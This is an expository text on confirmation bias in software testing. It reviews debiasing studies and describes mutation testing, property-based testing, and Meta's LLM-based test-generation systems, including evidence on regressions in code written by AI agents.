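Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, offered 86 psychology students 16 short arguments for and against making everyone at their university take two years of mathematics. The students took notes, then wrote an essay for whichever side the researchers assigned. Half were free to read as much or as little as they liked. The researchers told the other half to get a balanced understanding and to read arguments on both sides.

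An essay counted as biased if it left out the other side entirely. Without the instruction, 50% of the students wrote such an essay, compared with 27.5% with it.

The instruction changed what the students did with the arguments but had little effect on which ones they read. All but one student opened at least one page on the other side, and most opened nearly all of those pages. A similar instruction might therefore help a reviewer who notices that `average_rating` divides by the number of ratings and would otherwise assume that the author had handled zero. It would probably help less if the reviewer never thinks of products without ratings, because nobody has given them a list of counterexamples.

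Nearly all the students opposed the mathematics requirement. The instruction reduced the share of one-sided essays from 56% to 11% among students arguing against the requirement, and so for their own view. For students arguing for the requirement, the share was 43% with or without the instruction. The drop is encouraging for reviewers who believe that code is correct, although each group had only 19 to 25 students.

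In a second experiment, Wolfe and Britt gave 84 students a text explaining that a good argument needs more than facts. The text reduced one-sidedness among students who were good at argument but increased it among the rest.

Kliegr and colleagues report that slowing down and delaying a judgement reduced confirmation bias in several studies, but they describe research on such remedies as scarce and its results as mixed. Time alone may not be enough, since about 20 minutes of research left people more confident in the AI's wrong answers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

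### Training against bias

*An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, 2018) compared 118 developers who had attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on cognitive biases with 292 who had not. The experiment measured anchoring, not confirmation bias.

Each developer first answered a question about their last project. Some had to say whether they had written more than one line of code per hour, and others whether they had written fewer than 200. All of them then estimated the actual number. The question should have made no difference to the estimate, but it made a large one:

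| Number in the question | Median estimate without workshop | Median estimate with workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines per hour | 100 | 30 |
| 1 line per hour | 10 | 10 |

Leaving out three countries whose estimates were unusually high or low, the gap between the medians was 90 lines without the workshop and 20 with it. The researchers assigned the questions at random, but not the workshop, so the two sets of developers may have differed in other ways. The workshop also covered over-optimism, so developers may have learned to give lower figures, which would shrink the gap without making their estimates more accurate. The study could not check accuracy because nobody knew the developers' true productivity. Developers gave their estimates straight after the workshop, and Shepperd and colleagues warn that the effect may not last.

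Borowa and colleagues measured confirmation bias in pairs of people who had worked on the same software system. They randomly chose one person from each pair to attend a one-hour workshop, which taught participants to list several solutions to a design problem, with at least one drawback and one risk for each. Both partners then thought aloud, separately, about how to improve their system. A researcher who did not know who had attended the workshop counted the signs of bias, and a second researcher reviewed the count.

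In the 16 pairs of the main experiment, the members who attended the training workshop showed fewer signs of anchoring and optimism than the untrained members, and both differences were statistically significant. Trained members also averaged fewer signs of confirmation bias, 2.44 compared with 3.25, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). (The article prints 2.24, but its figures for the individual pairs average 2.44.) One pair, in which the untrained member showed 21 signs and the trained member six, accounts for the whole difference. Without that pair, the average is slightly higher for trained members. In another pair, the untrained member showed one sign and the trained member 11. Counts this uneven are weak evidence about whether the training reduces confirmation bias.

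Neither trial involved testing or reviewing code. Fuller specifications appeared to reduce positive test bias in the 1990s. Unlike a workshop, they give the tester the awkward cases directly. A tool can sometimes supply those cases when the specification does not.

### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests can detect faults deliberately added to a program. A tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and a surviving mutant contains a change that the tests cannot detect.

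This version of the age form's check is correct:

```
def accepts(age):
    old_enough = age >= 18
    return old_enough and age <= 65
```

Suppose a tester tries 18, 40 and 65, and all three pass. The tool then deletes the second condition, so the last line becomes `return old_enough`. This mutant behaves like Program A, so it passes all three tests, and no valid age could kill it. When the tester sees that it survived, they know they need a test above 65, even if they were sure the program worked. Another mutant, with `<` in place of `<=`, behaves like Program B, and the test of 65 kills it.

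Mutation testing can only change code that exists. If the author had forgotten the upper age limit, there would be no second condition to delete. Tests with ages 17, 18 and 40 would kill the usual mutants of the remaining check, but the program would still accept people aged 70.

Some mutants also behave exactly like the original. For whole-number ages, `age > 17` means the same as `age >= 18`, so no test can tell them apart. Programmers call these equivalent mutants, and people can waste a lot of time trying to kill them.

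Language models can write tests to catch mutants (artificial faults) that earlier tests missed. MUTGEN, the tool in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), killed 89.5% and 89.1% of the mutants in two collections of small Java exercises. It outperformed EvoSuite and a language model that received no guidance from mutants.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that applies the idea to the company's own software. Given a description of a past privacy fault, ACH uses a language model to plant similar faults in existing code. It keeps the faults that the current tests miss and tries to discard equivalent mutants. It then asks the model for a test that passes on the original code and fails on the damaged version.

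ACH produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes (units of code). Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, however, they judged only 36% relevant. They tended to accept tests that covered a tricky case or ran substantial code for the first time. Of the 571 tests, 277 did not run any new lines, so a team that looked only at coverage would have discarded almost half of them.

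Engineers did not have to examine equivalent mutants, because ACH offered them only tests that had killed a mutant. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) claims that language models have overcome the barriers to using mutation testing efficiently at scale. But when an engineer accepts a test, that shows the test looked useful, which is weaker evidence than catching a real fault. Every ACH test must also pass on the current code, so it treats the current behaviour as right. For `discounted`, such a test would expect the current result, $16.95.

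### Searching for a counterexample

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input of some kind, and a tool searches for an input that breaks it. The shop's specification implies that a discounted price is never more than half a cent away from exactly 85% of the original. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, the rule looks like this:

```
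@given(integers(min_value=0))
def test_rounding(cents):
    assert abs(100 * discounted(cents) - 85 * cents) <= 50
```

The calculation is in hundredths of a cent to avoid fractions. Hypothesis generates many prices, and when one breaks the rule, it searches for a simpler price that also breaks it. Here it would probably end up with a price of 1 cent. The exact discounted price is then 0.85 cents, which rounds to 1, but the function returns 0.

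The tester could find the fault without suspecting the rounding or working out any prices, but they had to take the rule from the specification. If they had taken it from the code and written "the result is never more than the exact price", the faulty function would have passed for every input.

A property can also be weaker than the specification. The shop rounds half a cent up, so an item costing 10 cents should cost 9 after the discount, but this rule would also accept 8.

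The method also helps with valid inputs. A tool that tries 100 random valid ages, with repeats allowed, has an 88% chance of finding Program B's fault, compared with 21% for a tester who tries ten different valid ages.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that tests a given Python file, module or function. The agent works out properties the code should have, writes Hypothesis tests for them and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent decides whether it has found a real bug or a false alarm. It revises the test after a false alarm. If it concludes that the bug is real, it writes a report with a short script that reproduces the failure.

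The article reports that the agent found diverse bugs with few false alarms. The agent goes further than mutation testing because it looks for faults in the code as it stands. But it both chooses the properties and judges the failures, so if it misunderstands what the code should do, it can write a convincing report of a bug that does not exist.

### Tests that are meant to fail

Most generated tests pass when the tool writes them. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper from Meta, calls these "hardening" tests. They protect against regressions, which are later changes that break existing behaviour. A "catching" test is meant to fail on a newly proposed change, exposing a fault before the team accepts it. The paper argues that researchers have concentrated on hardening and neglected catching.

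Suppose a developer tidies up `accepts` and accidentally drops the upper limit. A test that checks that the form rejects an age of 66 passes on the old version and fails on the new one. The tool can then report that the form used to reject 66 and now accepts it, and prompt the developer to say whether they expected that, so the developer doesn't have to think of a question that could reveal the mistake.

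Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, tried two ways of producing such tests. The simpler one treats the proposed change as a mutant and looks for a test that gives different results on the change and the old version. The other asks a language model what the change is for and how an attempt at it could go wrong. This method turns those risks into mutants of the old version, writes tests that kill them, and runs the tests on the actual change.

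They compared both with ordinary hardening tests. A "candidate" is a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one, whether or not the new behaviour is a fault:

| How the tool wrote the tests | Tests | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| By-products of another system, failing by coincidence | 13,001 | 0.2% |
| Hardening tests that only had to pass on the old version | 4,499 | 2.0% |
| Hardening tests that had to add coverage | 1,440 | 0.9% |
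| Hardening tests that had to kill mutants | 754 | 0.8% |
| Treating the change as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% |
| Using the purpose and risks of the change | 811 | 6.4% |

Becker and colleagues say that methods that take the change into account produced about four times as many candidates as hardening tests. That ratio holds for the two stricter kinds of hardening test, but it falls to roughly two to one for the first kind.

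Almost all candidates were false alarms. Some relied on details that a developer could legitimately change, such as the order of items in a list, and others contained mistakes of their own. Engineers on the project filtered the candidates and contacted the developers of 41 changes. Eight developers confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures.

### What the alarms cost

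An author needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. At five minutes each, the 33 that did not lead to a confirmed bug would have taken under three hours, a small amount of work for preventing four serious failures. The larger effort came earlier, when the team examined 600 candidates by hand to learn which patterns signalled a false alarm. Using language models as judges later cut human review by about 70%. The team also ran the system overnight, on spare computing capacity, and only on changes that another tool had marked as high risk.

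The success rate of eight in 41 depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the changes. An author who is confident in a change may say that the new behaviour is intended without thinking much about it, and the alarm then counts as false. Confirmation bias could therefore cause some real bugs to be counted as false alarms. Becker and colleagues did not design the trial to measure this.

A reported failure is harder to judge when nobody specified the behaviour in question. For example, `average_rating` crashes if a property-based test passes it an empty list, but the specification may not require an answer for products without ratings. The negative tests in the bowling experiment had the same problem. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains agents to write tests for reported bugs, warns its test-writing agent that a failure proves only that the code doesn't satisfy the assertion. The agent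 still has to establish that the bug report requires what the assertion checks.

Tools can also automate the confirming check. *ADAPT* (2026) generates tests for pull requests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one, the reverse of a catching test. These tests record what a change does and fail if later code alters that behavior, even if the behavior is wrong.

### Code written by agents

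None of these trials measured whether a remedy helps people find faults in code written by an agent. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues in which language models did the separate tester's job. The models detected more faults when given only the task description than when also given the code, but no human reviewers took part.

Meta (2026) argues that testing has to change because agents now produce code so quickly, and proposes catching tests as an answer. The trial by Becker and colleagues covered high-risk changes in general, so it does not show how well catching tests work on changes made by agents.

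Two studies give reasons to expect them to be useful there. Moran found that existing tests ran only 27.0% of the Python lines that agents had changed, and ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of the Python pull requests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed ten models through long series of requests on the same software. Breaking something that had worked was the most common kind of new failure for nine of the ten models, and made up 31% of new failures overall. In 1,111 of 1,251 such cases, the agent broke behaviour it had added itself for an earlier request. Language models categorized the failures, so these percentages are approximate.

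A test that compares a change with the previous version could expose many of those regressions. It would be less useful for finding the other common failures in that study, unverified assumptions and missed requirements, because the old version may also lack the right behaviour. When an agent writes `discounted` for the first time, there is no earlier function to compare it with.
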